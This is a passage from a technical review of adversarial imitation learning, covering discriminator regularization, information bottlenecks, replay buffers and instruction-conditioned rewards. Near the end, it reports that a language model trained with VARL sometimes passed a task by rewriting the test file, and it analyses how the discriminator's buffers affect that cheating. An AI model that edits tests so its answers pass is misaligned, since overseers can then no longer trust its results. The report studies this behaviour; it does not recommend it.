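|---|---|---|
| Tasks | up to six simulated bodies | ten, including tasks for a five-fingered hand |
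| Demonstrations | up to 10, keeping every 20th step | 11, keeping every 20th step |
| Settings | one main configuration, 5 seeds | random combinations of 43 to 57 design choices |
| No regularizer | fails off-policy on all but the easiest task | excellent on four tasks after tuning |
| Spectral normalization | slight improvement when used alone | best overall |
| Gradient penalty | close to the expert | slightly behind spectral normalization |

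Blondé and colleagues trained agents *off-policy*, meaning from a replay buffer of past behaviour. Without a gradient penalty, the agents collected almost no reward. Combining spectral normalization with randomly softened labels for the expert data helped considerably, but returns stayed far below the expert's. Adding the gradient penalty brought the agents close to expert performance, and softening the labels as well gave little further benefit. All of these agents already smoothed the value estimate with respect to actions, so this couldn't replace smoothing the reward.

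The penalty mattered much less when the agents learned *on-policy*, using only the current policy's behaviour. They reached peak performance without it, and got there sooner on Ant and HalfCheetah. The penalty sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d and gave the best results on Humanoid, the most complex body. This supports Blondé and colleagues' claim that off-policy value learning amplifies a steep reward. It also limits how far their main result applies to AGILE, which trains its discriminator from a replay buffer but its policy on-policy.

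Orsini and colleagues tested the claim across a much wider range of settings, training more than 500,000 agents. They first randomly set 57 design choices for each of more than 120,000 agents. They then removed clearly poor options and trained over 250,000 more agents with 43 choices still varying. They scored each agent by its average return over all of training, which favors agents that learn quickly. For each regularizer, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the score to expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

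Spectral normalization performed best overall in Orsini and colleagues' comparison. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were level with one another and only slightly behind. *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network during training, and *weight decay* steadily shrinks the weights. Both are standard in classification, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen either used in adversarial imitation. The best dropout settings were unusually strong, dropping half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units.

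In a further experiment with 30 seeds, they set most choices to their best values and retuned the discriminator's learning rate and the observation scaling for each regularizer. The regularizers then brought little or no improvement on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. They mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, and more with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from a trained agent. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, positive-unlabeled learning did better than spectral normalization, but in Blondé and colleagues' tests it failed to produce an expert-like policy in any environment.

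In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that the two studies complement each other. They argue that dropout and weight decay also limit the Lipschitz constant, but less directly. They cite a result that dropping a share r of a layer's units multiplies the layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r. At Orsini and colleagues' best settings, that would reduce the constant of a network with one hidden layer to an eighth of its original value, although the network could cancel the reduction by learning larger weights.

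The reply accounts for dropout and weight decay, but not for the agents that did well without any regularizer. Orsini and colleagues found that these agents needed a very low discriminator learning rate, and suspect that slow learning itself acts as a regularizer. It might do this by keeping slopes small, but testing that would require measuring the slopes of their unregularized discriminators. Without such measurements, any method that works could be counted as an indirect Lipschitz limit.

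Blondé and colleagues measured slopes in their own agents and report that how consistently a discriminator stays within the limit strongly predicts the agent's performance, which makes a causal role plausible. But they note that "necessary" holds only for their configuration. Orsini and colleagues' results are the better guide for building a new agent, because they show that several regularizers work and that an unregularized discriminator needs more careful tuning. It remains unclear why spectral normalization did so much worse in the smaller study, since the two studies differ in too many settings.

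Robotics groups continue to use both methods. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses spectral normalization in a system that learns to navigate from as little as one real-world demonstration. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) trains robots to avoid obstacles using a gradient penalty with g = 1, computed at mixtures of expert and stored agent behaviour. It describes limiting the Lipschitz constant as common practice. None of these robots receives written instructions.

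### Penalties when the input includes words

An instruction-conditioned discriminator receives a state and a sentence, and a sentence can't change by a small amount. There is no instruction halfway between "go to the red ball" and "go to the blue ball". But networks turn sentences into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that can be mixed, and the discriminator's output can be differentiated with respect to those numbers. The designer therefore has to decide whether the gradient penalty should cover both the state and the embedding or only the state.

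| Where the penalty acts | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of states under one instruction, state gradient only | leaves the score free to change sharply between instructions | needs an expert example for the agent's instruction |
| Mixtures of states and embeddings, both gradients | needs no matching of instructions | punishes sharp differences between instructions |
| Matching expert pairs, both gradients | needs no mixtures | limits slopes only near expert examples |

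Penalizing the embedding too strongly can make the discriminator score different words too similarly. Suppose the embeddings of the two ball instructions are 0.5 units apart and the logit's Lipschitz constant is 1. When the agent stands at the red ball, its logits under the two instructions can differ by at most 0.5. If they are 0.25 and −0.25, the agent earns 0.83 for following the instruction and 0.58 for going to the wrong ball. The agent still earns more by obeying, but it can ignore the colour and get at least 70% of the full reward.

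If the embeddings are trained along with the discriminator, training can move them apart, which allows larger logit differences under the same slope limit. At a distance of 5 units, the limit allows a difference of up to 5. A frozen, pretrained encoder keeps the embeddings fixed, and sentences that differ in one word may lie close together.

Leaving the embedding out of the penalty avoids the blurring, but each agent state should then be mixed with an expert example that has the same instruction. Random pairing would mostly mix the results of different tasks. AGILE's batch contains 128 expert examples for 990 possible instructions, so if all instructions were equally common, only about 12% of the agent's states would have a matching expert example in the batch. The expert examples therefore have to be looked up by instruction. Even then, averaging two GridLU images produces half-transparent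 blocks that never occur in the world. On BabyAI, it isn't obvious how to average two episodes, since they consist of discrete actions and can differ in length.

Text-to-image networks faced the same choice earlier. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DF-GAN*, trained a discriminator on three kinds of pairs: real images with matching descriptions as positives, and generated images and real images with wrong descriptions as negatives. The last group corresponds to mismatched-instruction negatives. Their *matching-aware gradient penalty* applies only to the positives:

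λ E_matching[(‖∇_x D(x, e)‖ + ‖∇_e D(x, e)‖)^p]

where x is the image, e is the embedding of its description, and λ and p set the penalty's strength and shape. The target is 0, and the penalty covers both inputs. Since it acts only at correct pairs, the discriminator can still give a low score to the same image with a wrong description, provided that the wrong description's embedding is far enough away for the score to fall.

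Tao and colleagues also removed a second output, used in earlier networks, that scored how real an image looked without considering the text. They argue that this output encouraged the generator to produce any realistic image and weakened the penalty's effect. Blank Conditioning adds a similar text-free score to an agent's reward. A later text-to-image network, DMF-GAN, compares images with individual words, according to *A Survey on State-of-the-art Deep Learning Applications and Challenges* (2024). Word-level feedback could help an agent distinguish "red" from "blue".

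However, the image results may not transfer to agents. Tao and colleagues want a smooth surface around real images because the generator follows the discriminator's gradient towards them. A policy never receives that gradient, so if the penalty flattens scores only around the expert's examples, an agent still far from them may not benefit.

Spectral normalization doesn't require choosing where to penalize the gradient, but it doesn't fully limit how sharply the output of AGILE's network can change. In that network, each word of the instruction multiplies the image features by learned factors. A factor of 4 quadruples a feature even if the layer's weight matrix amplifies nothing. Guaranteeing a Lipschitz constant would require limiting these factors too, which would restrict how strongly a word can change the output.

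In these experiments, only AGILE's weight limit was tried on an agent that follows instructions, and the evidence for it is Bahdanau and colleagues' remark that it was crucial. Neither the gradient penalty's off-policy advantage nor spectral normalization's lead over the alternatives has been shown for such agents. A test in BabyAI would take little compute. Training Agent Fake Conditioning with no penalty, with a penalty on the observations alone, and with a penalty that includes the embedding would show whether smoothing helps. Scoring the same episode under instructions that differ only in a colour word would show whether smoothing also makes the scores less sensitive to the colour named.

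## Limiting what the discriminator can learn from

A discriminator whose score changes gradually can still rely on differences between expert and agent that don't matter to the task. Żołna and colleagues added spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the score can change, to GAIL on simulated robot arms. It helped slightly, but the agent still failed once the scene contained irrelevant blocks. Another approach is to restrict the discriminator's inputs or capacity so that it can no longer identify the expert from habits or camera noise alone.

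### Memorized starting positions

The irrelevant blocks caused trouble because the discriminator had memorized their positions in each of the 100 demonstrations. The agent's episodes began with the blocks elsewhere, so the discriminator could tell them from demonstrations by the block positions alone. When Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes with the block positions from the demonstrations, the agent did much better. They also recorded 25 extra demonstrations that they didn't use to train the discriminator. The discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 and the new ones below 0.5, as if they came from the agent.

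They argue that general regularization can't remove this problem because the discriminator has to get the cube's position from the same image. If the irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the relevant one, strong regularization may make the problem worse. The early-stopping agent scored about 165 out of 200 on plain lifting and 30 with the extra blocks, using randomly distorted images (changed brightness, cropping, rotation, added noise). Without the distortion, its scores fell to about 115 and 5.

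Their own method, TRAIL, gives the discriminator examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. These are the first 10 frames of expert and agent episodes, when neither has made progress on the task. With G for GAIL's usual discriminator objective, TRAIL maximizes

G(expert, agent) − 1[accuracy ≥ 1/2] · G(early expert, early agent)

where the bracket equals 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the discriminator can tell early frames apart, training makes it unlearn whatever it used. With the extra blocks, this raised the score to about 180, although without image distortion it reached only about 10.

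Irrelevant differences are also likely when demonstrations come from several sources. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) notes that researchers typically pool such demonstrations into one dataset.

### Smaller networks and hidden actions

A small discriminator has less capacity to memorize. Żołna and colleagues tried a tiny one on top of a fixed network with random weights, which makes coincidental patterns harder to pick out. Combined with early stopping, it did better than behavioural cloning in the scene with extra blocks, but clearly worse than TRAIL. Orsini and colleagues found that a single hidden layer worked best on all ten of their tasks. The layer's width generally mattered little unless it was very small, but with human demonstrations, narrower layers did significantly better. This suggests that discriminators overfit more easily to human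 habits than to those of a trained agent.

Hiding the expert's actions removes another set of habits that the discriminator could learn from. In the same study, discriminators that saw only states did almost as well as those that also saw actions, and they did better on a door-opening task with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suspect that timing was the reason, since some human demonstrations ran longer than the agent's 200-step limit and the agent had to make similar movements at a different speed. AGILE's expert examples are single goal states, which also hide the expert's route.

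### Input noise

Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs makes small differences between the expert and the agent harder to detect. Suppose that on some scale the expert's behaviour lies at 1 and the agent's at −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best discriminator then classifies only 84% of the noisy examples correctly, and its score rises gradually between the two points. GAIL's reward rises with it, from 0.13 at the agent's position to 0.69 halfway and 2.13 at the expert's.

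If the two lie at 10 and −10 instead, the same noise has almost no effect, and the reward is practically zero until the agent is close to halfway. The noise has to be large at first and shrink as the agent improves, which is how Hausman and colleagues used it. Its size is hard to choose by hand because the right amount depends on a distance that keeps changing.

### The variational discriminator bottleneck

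Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, add the noise to a learned summary of the input and let training adjust its size. An encoder turns each input x into a Gaussian distribution E(z|x) over a code z of 128 numbers, with a mean and a variance for each. The discriminator classifies a random draw from that distribution, using a single linear unit. Training solves

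min over D, E:  E_expert[−log D(z)] + E_agent[−log(1 − D(z))]
subject to  E_x[KL(E(z|x) ‖ r(z))] ≤ I_c

where r is a standard Gaussian, and the average in the second line covers expert and agent examples equally. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the code's distribution for x departs from r. If it were zero for every input, all inputs would produce the same distribution and the code would carry no information. Its average is an upper bound on the information that passes from input to code, so I_c caps that information.

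For one number in the code, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

With means of 1 and −1 and σ = 1, as in the noise example, each code distribution has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the prior, which is the cap Peng and colleagues used. The encoder can't move the codes much further apart without exceeding that cap, however far apart the raw inputs are.

Separating two equally common classes perfectly takes one bit of information, so Peng and colleagues suggest a cap below 1. The formula above uses natural logarithms, which make one bit about 0.69, so only a cap below 0.69 guarantees that the two classes' noisy codes overlap. With a cap of 0.5, no discriminator can classify more than about 95% of the codes correctly.

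An adaptive multiplier β enforces the cap. The loss includes the term β(E_x[KL] − I_c), and after each update of the network

β ← max(0, β + α(E_x[KL] − I_c))

with a step size α of 0.00001. The multiplier grows while too much information gets through and shrinks when there is room to spare. With a small fixed β, the agents did no better than with GAIL. A large one sped up early learning but led to a worse final result, and the adaptive version did best overall. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D) computed at the code's mean, so the sampling noise doesn't enter the reward.

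Peng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid that learned each skill from one motion-capture recording. The table gives the average error in the joints' rotation, in radians, over three training runs.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, noise on inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
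| GAIL, noise on last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Programmed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cuts GAIL's average error over the five skills from 0.83 to 0.33. Adding a gradient penalty lowers it to 0.27, compared with 0.20 for the programmed reward. Noise alone helped much less and made no clear difference on the cartwheel or the run. Peng and colleagues explain that without the bottleneck's cap, the network can learn a representation in which the noise is negligible.

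The bottleneck mattered most when the demonstration was a 64-by-64-pixel video. Only the agent trained with the bottleneck learned to run. GAIL and a reward based on the pixel difference between the video and the agent's image both failed. The video showed a synthetic scene, so real footage with changing light and backgrounds remains a harder test.

Orsini and colleagues didn't include the bottleneck among their regularizers, so their ranking doesn't show how it compares with spectral normalization. In image generation, Peng and colleagues found that training tended to diverge when they combined the two.

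The cap limits how much information gets through the bottleneck, but not which information. Whether the blocks match a memorized list and whether the robot has lifted the cube are both yes-or-no facts, so they fit through equally well. When the task includes instructions, the bottleneck should come after the network has combined state and instruction. Whether a state fulfils the given instruction takes at most one bit to encode, but a code computed from the state alone would have to preserve the answer for every possible instruction, and GridLU-Relations has 990 of them.

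### Extracted features instead of raw text

A designer who knows which properties matter can pass only those to the discriminator. *Right in the Right Way* does this for language models with a *feature map* φ, a function that turns an output y into a shorter description z = φ(y). The discriminator compares the expert's and the model's outputs using only z, so two outputs with the same description get the same score. Its best possible score is again e/(e + a), where e and a are now densities over z.

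For repairing computer programs, φ removes the model's reasoning and keeps the finished code. For stories, a second language model summarizes the plot, style and tone. When the discriminator read full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length. The model's stories then swung between long and short during training, and their quality reward was lower. Summaries made training more stable, although the researchers say their engineering effort reduced instability without eliminating it.

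For an agent in a grid, the discriminator could receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. This removes camera noise, but someone has to write or train the extractor that produces the list, and any property the list leaves out can no longer affect the reward.

### Too little information for the instruction

Every restriction risks removing something that the instruction refers to. For example, suppose a discriminator has to recognize when a circle and a square are next to each other in a row of five cells, but can only add one number for the circle's column to another for the square's column. The shapes are adjacent when the circle is in column 1 and the square is in column 2, and also when the circle is in column 4 and the square is in column 5. Swapping the squares between these two arrangements puts the shapes in columns 1 and 5, and in columns 4 and 2, which are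 not adjacent. Both pairs of arrangements use the same four numbers, so the two successes have the same combined score as the two failures, and no choice of numbers can score every success above every failure.

A hidden layer can fix this by combining the two positions. Orsini and colleagues preferred a single hidden layer for controlling simulated bodies and hands, but no instruction in those tasks specifies a relation between objects. Their preference is therefore weak evidence about how small an instruction-conditioned discriminator can be.

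A discriminator without memory fails in a similar way. Suppose a room contains two identical boxes and the instruction is to pick up the one in front of the agent. Every expert episode ends with the expert holding a box. If every agent episode also ends with the agent holding a box, but half the time it is the wrong one, a discriminator that receives only the final view cannot distinguish the episodes, so its best output is 1/2 for all of them. The agent then earns a reward of 0.69 for either box. The recurrent discriminator that Żołna and colleagues used on BabyAI avoids this problem, though they report no test of one without memory. They note that earlier work used only instructions whose completion could be checked from the final observation.

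Held-out labelled examples can help diagnose both problems. A discriminator that accepts the training demonstrations but rejects new ones has memorized irrelevant details. A discriminator that can't separate successes from near misses even in its training data probably lacks capacity or information.

### Human instructions in a playroom

The largest test of these ideas with natural language is *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020). The group built a simulated 3D playroom with randomly arranged toys, furniture and shelves, where pairs of people played "language games". One player, the *setter*, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around, and typed an instruction or question. The other, the *solver*, had to carry it out or answer it. The group recorded 610,608 episodes, about two years of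 interaction, with 320,144 different setter utterances.

The discriminator received the solver's camera images and the text, but not the solver's movements. Abramson and colleagues reasoned that cloning could teach the actions while the adversarial reward kept the agent in situations typical of people. They worried that with such rich input, the discriminator might memorize the exact colour of a patch of pixels and ignore what was happening. They therefore randomly cropped, rotated, shifted and sheared its images, and gave it a second objective called *language matching*:

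L = L_matching + 0.01 L_adversarial

The matching loss trains the network to decide whether an image and an instruction come from the same human episode. The mismatched pairs resemble those in Expert Fake Conditioning, but here the matching loss shapes the layers that the adversarial score relies on, and the matching output isn't used as the reward. Because of the weight of 0.01, those layers learn mostly from language matching.

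The policy had language matching as an auxiliary objective too, and it also had to decide whether a named object, such as a yellow duck, was in view. The group first compared combinations on one simple task, putting a named object on the bed, using 40,498 successful human episodes. They then trained agents on the full language games and asked people to judge recordings of the agents acting as solvers.

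| Training | Object on the bed | Success in language games, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward and auxiliary objectives, no cloning | no improvement over an untrained agent | not compared |
| Cloning | fetched objects at random | 20.1% |
| Cloning and adversarial reward | reasonable | not compared |
| Cloning and auxiliary objectives | about the same or better | 37.3% |
| All three | best | 46.8% |
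| All three, with replayed human setters | not compared | 57.0% |

The auxiliary objectives add 17 percentage points to cloning, the adversarial reward adds almost 10 more, and replaying instructions from human setters adds another 10. Without replay, a second copy of the agent invents the instructions during practice, and early in training many of them are impossible to carry out. The margins of error are about 1 point, but they cover only the sampling of episodes. The group trained each version twice and picked one run for rating, so differences between training runs could be larger than those margins.

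The best agent succeeded 59% of the time when people gave it instructions live, while human solvers succeeded in more than 90% of the recorded games. More demonstrations would probably have narrowed the gap, since each doubling of the data raised scores on scripted tests by a similar amount. On instruction-following tests, the gain from more data was larger with the adversarial reward than without it.

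The bed task doesn't show which auxiliary objective mattered, because the group never applied them to only the policy or only the discriminator. Some evidence suggests that the discriminator used the words in the instruction. In one episode, the agent put a white robot on the bed and earned rewards for finding it and placing it there. When the researchers changed the colour in the instruction to one that no robot in the room had, the reward for the same behaviour dropped. They also noticed that when a discriminator gave low scores to human episodes outside its training data, the agent usually behaved poorly.

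The discriminator's memory covered only about one second. It could recognize someone placing a robot on a bed, but it couldn't check where the solver had stood when the instruction arrived, or whether the solver had completed the first of two requested actions. For such instructions, the agent had to rely on what it learned from cloning.

### Starting from a cloned policy

Abramson and colleagues conclude from the bed task that adversarial training is better at reshaping behaviour learned by cloning than at teaching new behaviour from scratch. Orsini and colleagues seem to disagree, since they started some runs with a policy pretrained by cloning and found very little gain on most tasks. The policy started well but quickly got worse, because its first updates came from a discriminator and a value network with random weights.

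However, the two groups used cloning differently. Orsini and colleagues used it only before adversarial training, so the policy could then lose what it had learned. In the playroom, the cloning loss stayed active throughout and kept pulling the policy back towards human actions. Cloning also had less room to help on most of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, because adversarial training already worked well on them from scratch. In the playroom, an untrained agent almost never does anything that resembles following an instruction.

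Adversarial agents in BabyAI learned to follow instructions from scratch, reaching success rates above 99% without cloning. But BabyAI has small rooms and a handful of actions, while the playroom agent controls a camera and a gripper 15 times a second. For complex control, keeping the cloning loss during adversarial training is safer. Someone who wants to use cloning only at the start could freeze the cloned policy at first and train the discriminator and the value network on its behaviour. This should prevent the early damage that Orsini and colleagues describe, but neither group reports trying it.

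## Replaying old negatives

A discriminator with restricted inputs can still forget mistakes the agent hasn't made recently. AGILE and many other methods therefore draw their negatives from a replay buffer, which mixes behaviour from recent and older policies.

If b is the density of the buffer's contents, the best possible discriminator now scores e/(e + b) instead of e/(e + a). For a mistake that experts never make and the agent no longer makes, e and a are both zero, but b stays positive while the buffer holds old examples of it, so the ideal score stays at 0. Even if those examples make up only 1% of the buffer, a batch with 128 negatives contains about one of them.

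A buffer also slows changes in the reward, which gives the value estimate more time to adjust. For example, an agent might show some behaviour a third as often as the expert, then suddenly start to show it equally often. An ideal discriminator trained only on the latest batch would cut the reward for that behaviour from 1.39 to 0.69 at once. With a buffer of the last ten batches, the reward would fall to 1.25 after one new batch, 0.92 after five and 0.69 after ten.

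### Keeping the latest samples or a random selection

How long a mistake stays in the buffer depends on which samples the buffer discards. A *first-in-first-out* buffer with room for k samples always holds the latest k. A *reservoir* holds a random selection of everything the agent has done. It stores the first k samples, then accepts the nth sample with probability k/n, overwriting a randomly chosen old one.

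This rule treats early and late samples equally. Each later sample m overwrites a given stored one with probability (k/m) × (1/k) = 1/m. The chance that sample n enters the reservoir and is still there after N samples is therefore

(k/n) × n/(n + 1) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) × … × (N − 1)/N = k/N

which doesn't depend on n. The table compares the two buffers for k = 100,000 after 10 million samples.

| | First-in-first-out | Reservoir |
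|---|---|---|
| Contents | the latest 1% | a random 1% |
| Average age of a stored sample | 50,000 samples | 5 million samples |
| Stored samples from the first million | none | about 10,000 |
| Stored samples from the latest 100,000 | 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| New samples needed to replace half the contents | 50,000 | 10 million |

A first-in-first-out buffer only postpones forgetting, because a mistake disappears from the buffer k samples after the agent last makes it. A reservoir loses old mistakes much more slowly, but it also takes in new ones slowly. If the agent discovers a way to fool the discriminator after 10 million samples, 100,000 samples of that trick make up only about 1% of the reservoir.

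The difference matters when an agent switches between solutions. Suppose the earlier agent, which succeeds 70% of the time on an instruction with four equally common goal arrangements, builds one arrangement for a long period before moving on to the next. With a short first-in-first-out buffer, the three abandoned arrangements score higher than the current one, so the agent gains by switching again. A reservoir that covers a full rotation contains all four equally, so each scores 0.59 and the agent gains nothing by switching.

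### AGILE's memory for each instruction

AGILE's buffer is first-in-first-out. It holds about 100 pairs per instruction on average, but the number varies because the environment doesn't draw the 990 instructions evenly, as Bahdanau and colleagues explain. About a quarter of the draws go to 150 instructions that ask the agent to move next to or onto an object. Each of these has some 167 stored pairs, or 5.6 episodes. The other 840 instructions, which ask the agent to arrange objects, have about 89 pairs each, or 3 episodes. With an average of three episodes, about 5% of these instructions will have no negatives in the buffer at any given moment, just by chance. Giving every instruction its own small reservoir would close these gaps.

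But instructions share words, so the discriminator can learn about one instruction from another's negatives. If the five spatial relations were equally common, each would appear in 20,000 stored pairs. When Bahdanau and colleagues withheld 10% of the instructions from training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest. This suggests that storing few negatives per instruction does limited harm when the instructions come from a small grammar, though human instructions share less structure.

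Bahdanau and colleagues also varied which states enter the buffer. They trained with 16 parallel workers, 15 for the policy and one for the discriminator. Storing states from all the workers gave the same performance as storing only those from the discriminator's worker. If all 16 act at the same speed, the buffer covers the latest 1.6 million steps across all workers when one worker fills it, and only the latest 100,000 when all of them do. Reaching sixteen times further back therefore seems to have made no difference. Both spans are very short compared with the 500 million steps of training, though, so we can't tell from this comparison how a buffer that reached much further back would perform.

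A larger buffer spreads the discriminator's uses of each pair over a longer period but doesn't change their average number. In the published procedure, the discriminator's worker adds 15 pairs and then makes one update. At ρ = 25%, that update draws 512 pairs and keeps 128 after the cutoff. On average, the discriminator therefore scores each pair about 34 times and trains on it 8 or 9 times before the pair leaves the buffer.

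### Negatives from outdated policies

GAIL discards the agent's behaviour after each update, which is one reason it needs so much practice. To reduce this, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) stores all experience in a buffer and trains both the discriminator and the policy from it. Whenever it draws an old step, it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator. The discriminator's objective is the same as GAIL's, except that the agent's data comes from the buffer instead of the current policy.

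Training therefore pushes the average of all past policies, rather than the current policy, towards the expert, and these aims can conflict. Suppose an instruction has two goal arrangements, A and B, which the expert builds equally often. Half of the buffer comes from a period when the agent built only A, and the other half comes from the current policy, which already matches the expert. A then makes up 75% of the buffer and B 25%. GAIL's reward is 0.51 for A and 1.10 for B, so the policy shifts towards B and away from a perfect match. AGILE's threshold would make this worse, because A's ideal score of 0.4 falls below it and a correct result would earn nothing.

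Importance weights would correct the mismatch by multiplying each stored sample's loss by a/b, the ratio of its density under the current policy to its density in the buffer. This turns the buffer average into an average over current behaviour. But the ratio is hard to estimate and can vary widely. A sample that is 100 times as likely under the current policy as in the buffer gets a weight of 100, almost as much as the rest of a 128-sample batch combined if the other weights are near 1. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out and found that this worked well in practice. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) calls the missing correction a fundamental problem because imitation isn't guaranteed to succeed when the buffer is far from the current policy.

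Replaying old negatives also introduces a delay, which can be seen in the xy game, where x is the agent's distance from the expert and y is the slope of the discriminator's penalty. A discriminator trained from a buffer adjusts y according to the average of recent values of x, so it keeps penalizing an error that the agent has already corrected. With steps of size 0.1 and a buffer of the last ten positions, this delay makes the players spiral outward by about 2.2% per step, compared with 0.5% without the buffer. With the gradient penalty that stabilized the original game, they converge by about 2% per step. A buffer helps against forgetting but can aggravate this kind of cycling, so it works best with some form of damping. The C-GAIL experiments fit this account, since GAIL-DAC oscillated despite its buffer and damping reduced the swings.

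Reusing old experience reduces the number of environment steps an agent needs. Orsini and colleagues compared PPO, an algorithm that learns almost entirely from the current policy's behaviour, with three algorithms that learn from a buffer. PPO needed significantly more steps, while the other three performed similarly to one another. All four setups drew the discriminator's negatives from a buffer, so the reduction came from reusing experience to train the policy. AGILE doesn't get this benefit because it uses its buffer only for the discriminator.

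### Old successes as negatives

A buffer stores the agent's successes along with its failures, and the discriminator trains on both as negatives, so each stored success is a false negative. Keeping older episodes can reduce the share of successes in the buffer. Suppose the success rate rises steadily from 0 to 90% over training and the discriminator judges whole episodes. At the end, about 90% of the episodes in a short first-in-first-out buffer are successes, compared with 45% in a reservoir sampled evenly from all of training. If the agent's successes are distributed like the expert's, a success receives a reward of 0.75 with the first buffer and 1.17 with the second.

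The advantage reverses if the policy collapses. When success drops from 90% to 20%, a first-in-first-out buffer stays full of old successes until new data replaces them. Until then, a success scores about 0.53, whereas it would score 0.83 with negatives from the current policy. The agent therefore gets a weaker reward for succeeding just when it needs to relearn how.

The type of buffer also affects the best setting for AGILE's cutoff. With ρ = 50% and accurate scores, the cutoff removes every success from a reservoir in which 45% of the samples are successes. In a buffer with 90% successes, 80% of the negatives it keeps are false. But a reservoir also holds many clumsy failures from early training, and the cutoff discards near misses before these because near misses score higher. Someone who replaces AGILE's buffer with a reservoir should therefore tune ρ again.

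### Buffers in motion imitation

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trained simulated characters to carry out tasks in the style of recorded motion clips. The policy learns from the latest batch of 4,096 samples, while the discriminator draws its negatives from a buffer of 100,000 samples, or about 24 batches. Peng and colleagues say the buffer stabilizes training by keeping the discriminator from overfitting to the latest batch. The buffer is too small to do much about forgetting, since it holds at most 0.1% of the 100 to 300 million samples in a full training run. They tested the system without its gradient penalty and without velocity information, but report no test without the buffer. Removing the gradient penalty caused large swings in performance even with the buffer in place.

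*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still uses this design to train a humanoid robot to keep walking after a push. Its discriminator judges eight-step windows of the robot's momentum and foot contact with the ground, together with the commanded velocity. A replay buffer stores the policy's windows, so each old negative keeps the command the robot was following. In simulation, the robot stayed upright after 91.4% of pushes, compared with 73.4% for a version of AMP trained on the same reference motions. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the choice of features. They varied the features and window length, but not the buffer.

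### VARL's two buffers

The method in *Right in the Right Way*, called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), combines both kinds of buffer. It trains a language model on prompts that come with a *verifier*, an automatic check such as a set of unit tests for repaired code, and with an example answer, usually written by a person. The model earns

reward = V × D

where V is 1 if its answer passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is one of the examples. The verifier handles correctness, so the discriminator only has to judge whether a correct answer resembles the examples.

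For each prompt, VARL's model writes eight answers, and training selects one at random as a possible negative. Only answers that pass the verifier enter the buffers, whereas AGILE's cutoff tries to remove successes from the negatives. VARL can use correct answers as negatives because a low discriminator score on them reflects style, while the verifier still determines correctness. An instruction-following agent without a programmed check can't separate style from correctness in this way.

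VARL draws half of the negatives in each batch from a first-in-first-out buffer of recent answers and half from a reservoir of all passing answers so far. It uses this mixture to counter forgetting and *mode cycling*, in which the model moves from one kind of answer to another as the discriminator learns to reject each. The recent half lets the discriminator respond quickly to new ways of fooling it. Late in training, answers from the first tenth of the run still supply about 5% of the negatives. VARL also stops updating the discriminator when it becomes too accurate.

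The reservoir could matter in one of the experiments, where the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target but could also pass by rewriting the test file. About 10% of the example answers used this cheat. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 of training, then fell to almost nothing, and the rate was 1% in a later comparison. A discriminator trained only on recent answers could bring cheating back. With cheating in 10% of the examples and 1% of the model's answers, its ideal score for cheating is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91, compared with 0.48 for honest answers. If 20% of the answers in the reservoir were cheats, the mixed batch would contain 10.5% cheats, and the score for cheating would fall to 0.49. The actual share in the reservoir isn't reported, and without a run that omits the reservoir, we can't tell whether it kept cheating low.

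### Tests of the buffer itself

Orsini and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on buffer size. They compared first-in-first-out discriminator buffers of 300,000, 1 million and 3 million samples, and the largest worked best. They describe the policy's buffer, which was equally large, as never erasing anything, so the largest discriminator buffer probably also held the agent's entire history. If so, an even mixture of all past policies worked better than recent behaviour alone, despite the mismatch with the current policy. They tested no buffer smaller than 300,000 samples, and their agents controlled simulated bodies and hands without instructions.

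The clearest evidence that replay helps is still that accuracy fell when Cai and colleagues removed their critic's stored answers, but this result doesn't show how long to keep old answers. None of these studies compares a first-in-first-out buffer with a reservoir of the same size, and none trains an instruction-following agent with and without old negatives. AGILE's comparison of workers comes closest, but it rests on a single remark without figures.

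## Reward thresholds and the pacing of discriminator updates

Even with good negatives, training can fail because of how the discriminator's score becomes a reward, when the agent receives that reward, or how fast the discriminator changes.

### Turning a score into a reward

The table compares AGILE's rule with five other functions of the score D. The log-odds reward comes from AIRL, a 2017 method related to GAIL. FAIRL, a later variant, multiplies the log-odds h by −e^h.

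| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | D = 0.99 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
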